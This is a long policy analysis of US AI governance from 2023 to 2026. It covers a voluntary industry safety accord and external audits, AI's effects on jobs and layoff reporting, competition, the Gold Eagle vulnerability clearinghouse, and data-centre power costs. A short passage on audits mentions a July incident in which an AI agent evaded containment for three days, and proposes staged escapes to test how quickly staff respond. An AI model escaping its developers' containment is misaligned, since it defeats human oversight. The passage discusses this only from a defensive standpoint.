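Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" from the industry. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord more carefully, telling the Associated Press that it balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including by finding better ways to make models safe. His concern for innovation is reasonable, because methods for controlling agents are new and a law requiring today's method could slow the search for a better one.

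Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a beginning. "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do," he said, as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The accord's text likewise states that it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

The accord also changed the administration's position on outside evaluators. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Trump had called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax, but he signed a document that calls for external audits. That makes it harder for officials to dismiss such audits, even if they still object to particular auditors.

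Robin Jia, who studies AI at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing". He points to the hacking incidents and expects the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. By his reasoning, good intentions may not be enough, because a company that pauses training is itself set back by the delay, while the benefit goes mostly to people outside it.

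Voters seem to side with the critics. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten respondents preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI. The poll shows broad demand for rules, though not for any particular form of audit.

Some developers have also asked for federal law. In June, OpenAI proposed a framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction. This is also a good argument against leaving audits entirely to private firms. A private auditor can check that a company tested its model for help with pathogens, but may lack the secret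 information needed to judge how dangerous the model's answers are.

States have already moved towards compulsory checks. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois has legislated for safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would include independent third-party evaluation.

A law requiring audits would solve several of the accord's problems. It could cover every frontier developer, define what the auditor must examine, and require the company to send serious findings to the government. It could also protect the auditor's independence, which is doubtful when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. American accounting law offers a precedent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the consulting work those auditors could sell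 to the companies they audit.

AI auditors also do not yet have detailed standards like the accounting standards financial auditors use. A law requiring audits immediately might produce a lot of paperwork and little knowledge of whether a model can escape. Congress could address this by requiring audits now and having CAISI, which already tests frontier models, write and update the technical standards.

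Even a good audit would be too slow to stop an incident like the one in July, which lasted three days. To stop an agent in that time, a company needs isolation, live monitoring, and staff with the authority to shut down a test. An auditor can examine those arrangements beforehand and stage an escape to see how long staff take to notice.

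## Jobs, wages and market power

An audit of whether a developer can contain its agents does not measure how many people the finished model will put out of work. Biden's 2023 order dealt with jobs and competition in separate provisions, and no duty in them was triggered by training compute or a test score. The main labour tasks were due 180 days after Biden signed the order, on 27 April 2024, regardless of what models could do at the time.

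### The labour duties in Biden's order

The worker principle in section 2(c), as printed in the Federal Register, promises workers "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining. It opposes deploying AI in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance or cause harmful disruptions to the labour force. The principle guided federal agencies but placed no duty on employers.

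Section 6 assigned tasks based on the principle. The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, had to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The labour secretary had to assess whether existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could support workers who lost their jobs to AI, and identify ways to strengthen that support, including new laws. The secretary also had to publish advice for employers on job loss, job quality and the collection of data about workers.

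The Council's *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2024, found little sign of damage to overall employment. The Council estimated that about 10 per cent of workers had jobs that were highly exposed to AI and made relatively simple demands, and it considered these workers the most vulnerable.

The Labor Department published eight principles for employers in May 2024 and more detailed advice that October. The department created no new rules, but advised employers to consult workers before introducing AI, tell them when it was in use, keep people in charge of important employment decisions, and retrain staff whose jobs AI replaced.

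The order also required guidance on pay, backed by the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Under the act, an employer may still owe a warehouse worker for the time she spends waiting for her next instruction, even if tracking software records her as idle.

Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 could not change the 1938 act, so employers still have to pay for those hours. The studies were already public, and the advice had never been binding. The main loss was the federal effort to promote the advice, since section 6 had told agencies to consider using their own programmes to encourage employers to follow it.

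### Competition

Section 5.3 of Biden's order directed agencies to use their existing powers to promote competition in AI, including by stopping unlawful collusion and addressing concentrated control of key inputs. It only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider acting, probably because the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the FTC.

Much of the rest was meant to help small businesses. The Commerce Department was to give start-ups better access to semiconductor research, equipment and data. The Small Business Administration was to set aside up to $2 million in bonus prizes for business accelerators that taught firms about AI. At 2024 prices, the full $2 million would have paid for less than 3 per cent of a training run at the order's reporting threshold. These measures could help small firms use AI, but could do little to change which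 companies build the leading models.

The commission was already using its own powers to investigate the partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025 its staff reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it harder for the developers involved to switch cloud providers. Revoking Biden's order did not affect these powers.

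Competition law has numerical triggers, such as the dollar value above which companies must notify the government of most mergers. A model's test score would be a poor substitute for this measure of a deal's size. A cloud company could shut out its rivals through an exclusive contract with the developer of a mediocre model. If ten competing firms all offered the same excellent model, none of them would have much power over its price.

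### Retraining since 2025

Trump's workforce policy concentrates on skills. In April 2025 he signed an order on AI education for young Americans, which set up a White House task force. According to the CHRO Association's *New executive order focused on building AI talent*, the Department of Labor was to work with employers to develop apprenticeships in AI-related occupations and encourage states to spend federal training money on AI skills.

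The AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed job loss more directly. HR Dive reports that it called for the Labor Department to use discretionary funds for the "rapid retraining" of workers displaced by AI. The plan also proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub. According to the department, the hub would track AI adoption, job creation and displacement, and plan for different scenarios.

In November 2025, the Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (2025) argued that the greatest challenge would probably be the speed of change, not job loss. Retraining is a sensible response if officials know which jobs are changing, but the hub meant to provide that information was still "closing in on" its launch when FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* covered a Senate bill on workforce data in 2026. In February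 2026, the department published a framework for teaching workers about AI, though Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026) notes that it set no new rules.

These measures contain no obvious counterpart to Biden's language on collective bargaining, surveillance and job quality, which mattered to people who keep their jobs as well as those who lose them.

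The only workforce provision in Trump's June 2026 order, section 2(f), gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force, according to the Federal Register text. The order does not address displaced workers, wages or private employers. Mint's opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says the Super Intelligence Force's task is to plan for threats, and argues that workers deserve just as much attention.

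In May 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on job displacement caused by AI, which the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources describes as the first by any governor. The order directs state agencies to work with academics, labour groups and industry. Trump does not appear to have issued an equivalent federal order.

### Young workers and the payroll data

The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help automate.

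Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, it rose by about 10 per cent. The study's headline figure combines the two changes:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in other jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

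Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6 per cent over the same period, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Their sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they trace the difference between their results and the surveys mainly to education, health care and public administration.

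Other economists reject the AI explanation. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis "flawed" in a critique of an earlier version of the study, which had reported a 16 per cent relative decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) objects to the timing. Defenders of the AI explanation reply that the gap, measured the same way, grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, which higher interest rates would not explain. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how large a part.

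Studies of the whole labour market find much less change. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, by researchers at Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab, examines the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the most exposed ones would fall, but they found it broadly stable.

The two results can both be right, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a decline among them can fail to show up in national totals. The Brookings data also end in the summer of 2025. In December 2026, a task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project and Nvidia similarly found no mass unemployment due to AI and mixed evidence on hiring, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in the question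 because it sells the chips that run AI models.

### How many firms use AI

If job loss depends on adoption, a policy needs a measure of adoption, and the existing measures differ widely. The last column of the table shows what would happen if Congress imposed a duty that applied once adoption reached 25 per cent.

| Measure | Figure | Reported by | Over 25 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 19.8% (May 2026) | U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) | No |
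| Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) | Yes |
| Workers using generative AI | 40.5% (August 2026) | EconoTimes | Yes |
| Working hours in which AI assists | 5.3% (August 2026) | EconoTimes | No |

A count of firms that use AI gives a three-person bakery the same weight as a bank with 30,000 employees. A count of workers who use AI includes someone who drafts one email a week with a chatbot. Hours worked with AI are the most relevant of these measures to employment, but workers have to estimate them.

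A threshold based on survey data also depends on the survey's wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any business function". Federal Reserve (2026) and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, both note the change. A law that based its threshold on the old question would have needed a new threshold when the wording changed.

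Most firms that use AI do not report cutting jobs because of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper based on a national survey, found AI-related employment decreases in only 2 per cent of firms. Two-thirds of users relied on AI solely to help workers with tasks. But 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, and firms that used it more broadly were more likely to report a decrease. Job cuts may be rare partly because most firms have adopted AI only lightly. The 2 per cent figure does not measure how many jobs those firms cut.

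AI adoption could also affect competition. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. If AI substantially lowers costs, large firms will benefit first. The Nvidia-backed task force proposes subsidised accounts and technical help for small businesses, but no funding has been confirmed.

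### Why capability predicts job loss poorly

Suppose AI lets each translator do twice as much work. If competition forces translation companies to pass on the savings, the price of a translation falls by half. Employment then depends on how many more translations customers buy. The industry needs the same number of translators if customers buy twice as many translations, and a quarter fewer if they buy only 50% more.

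Economists measure customers' response by the elasticity of demand, written as ε. When output per worker rises by a factor of A and prices fall in proportion, sales rise by a factor of A^ε. The number of workers needed is sales divided by output per worker:

workers = A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

With A = 2, the same model with the same test score cuts employment to about 71 per cent of its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, and raises it to about 141 per cent if the elasticity is 1.5.

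If one company dominates the market and keeps the old price, customers have no reason to buy more, and the company needs only half its translators. Competition policy can therefore affect how many jobs remain after a given improvement in AI.

Institutions also influence how AI affects jobs. A hospital may need a licensed person to sign off on a diagnosis, and a union contract may require retraining before dismissal. These are good reasons for Biden's decision to keep labour policy separate from the rules on dangerous models, but they are weaker reasons against testing, because a government that waits for employment figures may act years late.

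### A test of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure how well models do paid work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, models matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time.

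This resembles employment much more than an exam or a programming puzzle does, but it still tests individual tasks rather than whole jobs. Each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas an accountant also has to work out what a confused client needs, chase missing documents and take responsibility for mistakes. A model could do eight of her ten tasks well, and her employer would still need an accountant for the other two.

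Scores have also risen much faster than any visible effect on employment. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons, up from less than half for the best model three months earlier. The gap for young workers in the payroll study grew by only four percentage points in eleven months. If Congress had tied emergency benefits to a score of 50 per cent, it would have started paying them in 2025, when overall employment was stable.

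A score could still help officials decide where to look. If models suddenly became good at most of an insurance claims handler's tasks, the Labor Department could survey insurers and watch hiring in that occupation. A false alarm would cost only the money spent on the survey. Defenders of compute thresholds give training compute the same limited role.

The test would have to come from someone other than the developers. They currently have a commercial reason to report high scores, since they sell their models as capable workers, but they would have a reason to report low scores if a high one brought a tax or a duty.

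### The Warner-Hawley bill

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would require federal agencies and major companies to report every quarter on layoffs and other job losses linked to AI. The Labor Department would then publish a report for Congress and the public, according to Maruccia in *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal*. Members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. An employer's staffing decisions would trigger the reporting requirement, regardless of which model the employer used or how much compute went into training it.

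New York has already tried a simpler form of this. Since 2025 it has required employers to say in mass-layoff notices whether AI was a reason. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice filed in the following year cited AI. Yet in the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI, or 21 per cent of all cuts.

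Neither figure is very reliable. Attributing layoffs to AI sounds better to investors than admitting weak sales, but giving that reason on an official form may invite questions from regulators and unions. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

Asking only about layoffs would also miss most of what the payroll study found. Suppose a company has 1,000 junior employees, and each year 200 leave or are promoted and 200 replacements are hired. If it hires only 90 one year, its junior staff falls by 11 per cent, to 890, without any layoffs. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House bill, says it would also cover "hiring shifts", which would help. But if a manager never requests a new post, there may be no decision to report.

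Other states are trying the same approach. Giella reports that Connecticut's disclosure rule for layoffs took effect in October 2026 and that California's will follow in July 2027. California will also publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology. If these states define an AI-related layoff differently, nobody will be able to add up their figures.

Warner and the Republican Ted Budd have proposed a less demanding federal bill, the Workforce Transparency Act. Contributing workforce data would be voluntary, and agencies could not treat a company worse for refusing. FedScoop lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. Their support makes useful data more likely, but the employers with the most job cuts could still decline to take part.

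### What a labour trigger would have to measure

The simplest trigger is the unemployment rate, which the government already publishes every month. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed policies in June that depend on the level of unemployment, and notes that the company helps cause the disruption it wants to study.

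This kind of trigger avoids the argument about causes. A person who has lost a job needs money whether the reason was AI, a recession or a tariff. But it reacts late. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if everyone who lost a job in the 142,393 AI-related cuts were still unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.08 percentage points higher.

A more sensitive trigger could use the gap from the payroll study. It would have fired by July 2025 at a threshold of 10 per cent, but would still not have fired by June 2026 at 20 per cent. However, the gap can also grow for harmless reasons. If employment stayed level in exposed jobs and rose by 20 per cent in other jobs, the gap would be 17 per cent. A workable rule would therefore require both a gap and a fall in employment that lasts several quarters.

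It would also need better public data. Warner, Hawley and seven other senators wrote to the statistical agencies asking for new questions in the government's monthly survey of job openings and turnover, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI*. The questions would cover the occupations and wages of people who start and leave jobs, and how many hires, job postings and layoffs are directly related to AI. The occupation and wage questions are more valuable because employers can answer them from payroll records, whereas the AI questions depend on employers' opinions of why they hired or dismissed someone. The survey would also need workers' ages to detect a decline like the one in the payroll study.

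To attribute a decline to AI, officials would need to know how people use it at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate automation from assistance only because Anthropic publishes data on what its customers ask Claude to do. That data covers only one company's customers, and no law requires Anthropic to keep publishing it. A labour trigger might therefore need AI developers to report how customers use their models in each occupation.

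## Critical infrastructure, electricity and data centres

Presidents have also dealt with essential services mostly without using capability thresholds. Their orders use the word "infrastructure" for two problems. The first is that AI may disrupt these services, either because someone uses it to attack a power company, bank or hospital, or because the operator installs an AI system that fails. The second is that the data centres that train and run AI models draw so much electricity that they can strain a local grid and raise other customers' bills. Testing a model's hacking skill helps a government prepare for an attack but does not show how much power a data centre will use.

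### What section 4.3 of Biden's order produced

Section 4.3 of Biden's 2023 order applied to whole sectors, regardless of which models their operators used. As printed in the Federal Register, it gave agencies with authority over critical infrastructure 90 days to assess how AI could make their sectors more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and required them to repeat the assessment at least once a year.

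Nine agencies delivered the first assessments by the end of January 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed them in December 2024 and found that none measured both how likely a harm was and how much damage it would do. Officials therefore could not use them to decide, for instance, whether to spend more on preventing AI errors at water plants or attacks on payment systems.

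A Treasury report on AI and bank cybersecurity, published in March 2024, found that small institutions had less data than large banks for training fraud-detection systems. In April the Department of Homeland Security issued safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. The guidelines distinguish between criminals who use AI to break into a utility, intruders who tamper with the utility's own AI, and AI systems that fail because of poor design or installation.

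The guidelines were voluntary, but Biden's order gave his national security adviser and budget director 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate agencies' work on making all or part of them mandatory. The order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to consider doing the same. The 240 days ran out around 25 December 2024, less than four weeks before Trump revoked the order, and no agency appears to have issued a binding rule based on the guidelines.

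The department also set up the advisory board that the order required. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company. In November 2024 the board published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for safety among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. Two months later the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees.

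Section 4.3 also required trials of AI for finding flaws in government software. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, concluded in July 2024 that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. That was a fair judgement of the models of the time, but by the summer of 2026 officials were worried that AI would find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

### Section 2 of Trump's June order

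Trump responded in June 2026 with an order that set short deadlines, most of them 30 days. The table compares the tasks in section 2 with what was public by early December.

| Task | Known result | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Protect military and intelligence systems | The White House reports new cybersecurity rules | Existing budgets |
| Protect civilian federal systems | Agencies must fix certain dangerous flaws within three days | Existing budgets |
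| Help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | No public count of the operators helped | No dedicated fund in the order |
| Set up a vulnerability clearinghouse | Launched in July as Gold Eagle | No specific Treasury request for fiscal 2027 |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | No published finding | Existing grants, if any have money left |
| Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Nearly 500 engineers of all kinds hired through the US Tech Force in under a year | Existing budgets |

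The three-day rule, reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026), is the toughest item on the list. A 2021 directive normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw that attackers were already exploiting. CISA can use binding operational directives to impose such deadlines on civilian federal agencies, but not on private utilities or hospitals.

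The order offers help to private operators. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a nonprofit policy group, sees the order's repeated references to small operators as a sign that officials expect AI-assisted attacks to hit weakly defended organisations hardest. That seems right, but a better tool for finding flaws solves only part of a small operator's problem. Suppose a rural hospital with one IT worker gets access to a leading model, which finds 300 flaws in its systems. At two hours per repair, the worker would need 15 weeks to fix them all, working full-time on nothing else.

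The order does not provide money for more staff. It only directs the budget office to determine whether existing programmes have suitable money available, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes it as establishing a federal grant programme for AI vulnerability detection. Any such grants would go to applicants developing detection tools, whereas the hospital needs someone to install the fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that it was unclear how the government would pay for the expanded services to states and local authorities.

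### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse was due on 2 July, and the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, using what it called "existing authorities and resources". It is meant to sort reports of software flaws. If three banks scan the same open-source program, each may find the same flaw and report it separately to the volunteer who maintains the code. An official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) said the project would stop organisations from wasting effort on the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and have a team of government and industry engineers decide which to fix first.

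CISA launched the software for this in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the system takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. It then opens a case for reports that meet CISA's requirements in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinated disclosure, where the people who found the flaw and the maker of the affected software work on a fix before the details become public.

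SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee the clearinghouse's daily operations, but CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) named the Treasury as its manager. The Treasury probably does run it, since the June order gives it the lead. The White House declined to name the participating companies, so outsiders cannot tell which sectors the clearinghouse reaches.

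Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks at risk. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Warner had seen a draft that was "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent replied that the only change from the previous draft was to shorten the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30.

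Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which repairs to make first. That would still be useful when a model produces thousands of findings, because an operator who fixes the 20 most dangerous ones first is much safer than one who works through them in the order listed.

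CISA's staffing is a more immediate limit. The agency lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term. IBTimes UK reports that it has since added more than 200 in critical roles and expects over 400 more, which would bring the total replaced to about 600. In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said hiring the roughly 600 people CISA needed could take a year.

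The clearinghouse also depends on companies' willingness to share. On 12 November, members of the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law already protects some of this work. For example, it covers a utility that intercepts private messages while monitoring its network for intruders, which wiretapping law could otherwise forbid. The law was due to expire in December 2026, and without it company lawyers would have good reason to advise against sharing.

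Companies may also wonder how safe their reports will be. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's own financial crimes bureau in late November. No public evidence links that breach to Gold Eagle, but a central list of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target.

### Where a capability threshold helps

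A capability threshold suits attacks on infrastructure fairly well, because testers can measure a model's hacking skill before release and early access gives operators time to make repairs. One model may also threaten many operators at once, since utilities often run the same software.

The threshold is much less useful for AI that fails inside an essential service. Suppose a power company uses a small forecasting model to decide how much generation to schedule, and the model badly underestimates demand on an unusually cold night. The model may have no hacking ability. The danger comes from the company's reliance on it and the lack of a backup, and the company's regulators are best placed to check both. Bank regulators already work this way. Bracken reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, published a framework in November for supervising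 how banks use AI.

A capability threshold does not help a government manage data centres' demand for electricity, because a 100-megawatt data centre uses the same power whether it runs a model that can attack banks or one that writes advertisements. A data centre's power capacity also doesn't determine how much training it does. With cooling and other equipment included, one of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can supply about 71,000 of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a leading model, in about 40 days. The owner could instead spend those 40 days answering customers' questions with an old model, with the same effect on the neighbours' electricity bills.

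### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (415 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of global consumption. It expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 per cent of global consumption, or growth of about 15 per cent a year. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photos and stream films, but the agency identified AI as the most important cause of the growth.

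The forecast becomes much less certain after 2030. For 2035, the agency's scenarios range from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending on how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient it becomes and whether grids can meet the demand.

Supplying three per cent of the world's electricity to data centres is manageable overall, but their demand is geographically concentrated. The United States accounted for about 45 per cent of data centres' electricity consumption in 2024, and nearly half of American capacity was in five regions. A 100-megawatt site running constantly uses as much electricity as roughly 80,000 average American homes. A large city might supply that without much trouble, but a rural county might need new power lines and a substation.

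### The two data-centre orders of 2025

Six days before leaving office, Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land to lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers". Officials hoped to finish permitting by the end of 2025 and have the sites running by the end of 2027.

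Biden's definition of these data centres applied a capability threshold to a building, which is unusual. A data centre counted if a company could use it, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in performance or in the computing used to make it. Like the percentile that Hooker proposed for models, this standard changes as the field advances, which makes it hard to plan for.

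The government could set conditions for leasing its own land that it had no clear power to impose on data centres elsewhere. Biden's principles called for new clean power to match the demand from AI construction, and for companies to pay for the infrastructure they needed. Development was to proceed "without raising energy costs for American consumers and businesses". The order also called for better protection of AI laboratories against cyberattacks, physical threats and tampering with supplies. Officials were to favour sites near high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and to avoid areas where air pollution already caused an above-average cancer risk.

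Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. A project is a "Qualifying Project" if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The $500 million test adds little for data centres, because any facility that meets the definition already passes the 100-megawatt test.

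The Commerce Department may offer loans, grants or tax incentives to a project that qualifies under these thresholds. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost would presumably not trigger a full environmental review. Officials can put the project on a public permitting timetable. The order also directs agencies to speed up permits under the clean air and clean water laws and to offer suitable federal land. It does not require the owner to test a model, secure its weights or report a training run.

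| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to develop a model near the state of the art | Load, spending, national security or designation by a secretary |
| Main benefit | A lease on federal land | Faster permits, possible financial support and access to federal land |
| Electricity | New clean generation to match demand | Covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment; no matching rule |
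| Household bills | Building should not raise them | No equivalent principle |
| Security | Calls for stronger protection of AI laboratories | No safety or security duty |

The Trump administration kept part of Biden's plan. The day after Trump signed his order, the Energy Department announced four sites for AI data centres on its own land, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. But most developers build on private land, where they depend mainly on state and local approvals. Faster federal permits matter most to them when a project crosses wetlands, needs a new gas pipeline or accepts federal money.

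### Who pays for the grid

Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' bills depends on what it costs to serve and how the utility divides that cost. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A new data centre buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs an extra $50 million a year, the charge falls to 9.5 cents, because the new customer helps to pay for the existing grid. If serving it costs an extra $200 million, the charge rises to 10.9 cents. If the data centre then closes and the utility still has to pay for the equipment, the remaining customers pay 12 cents.

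A utility can prevent most of this by charging the data centre for its own connection and signing a contract that requires payment even if the data centre leaves. But state commissions generally approve the rates households pay, so federal action in 2026 has relied on persuasion. In January the administration and several governors urged PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, to hold a special auction for new power plants and charge the cost to data centres that had not arranged their own supply.

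In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to supply or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for the grid upgrades built to serve them. Biden's January 2025 order contained a similar principle, but Biden could have written it into a lease. Households have no obvious way to enforce the pledge. It may be most useful in rate hearings, where a state commission can ask a company to put its public promise into a contract.

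### Growth and local costs

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, provides good evidence for both sides. In December 2024 the state legislature's nonpartisan audit commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia and added $9.1 billion a year to its economy. Local governments collect large sums in property tax from data centres, which require little public spending on schools or roads. Supporters also argue that the United States will lose its lead in AI, and the investment that comes with it, if developers have to wait years for a grid connection.

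Most of those jobs come from construction. The commission reported that a typical large data centre employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once it is running. It found that existing electricity rates charged data centres a fair share of costs. It still expected the industry's growth to add $14 to $37, after inflation, to a typical household's monthly bill from the state's largest utility by 2040, because new power plants and lines raise costs for everyone on the system.

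Many residents also worry about water use, because some data centres evaporate water to cool their machines. The commission found that most sites in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. A national threshold for water would make little sense because the amount used depends on the cooling system and the local climate. A county can instead ask how much water a site will use before approving it.

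The growth case is strongest when the data centre brings its own power and pays for its connection, and weakest when a county gives up tax revenue to attract a site that employs 50 people. The benefits of a national lead in AI spread across the country, while the noise, construction traffic and diesel generators are local. Residents who object to a site may therefore not be mistaken about the national benefits.

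A 2025 Texas law regulates electricity load directly. It applies to new users that need 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have requested similar service elsewhere in the state, which discourages developers from reserving more capacity than they will use. Those that connect after 2025 must also be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. The Texas law would therefore cover a 90-megawatt data centre, which would fall below the federal threshold for faster permits.

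In August 2026 Texas went further and paused grid approvals. A pause gives planners time to work out how much demand is real and what the grid needs to serve it. However, it can delay developers who are ready to build a power plant alongside their data centre as much as those who expect the public grid to supply everything. Letting projects connect once they have secured enough new supply would protect households with less delay, provided somebody checks that the new plants get built.

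## Triggers used by other governments

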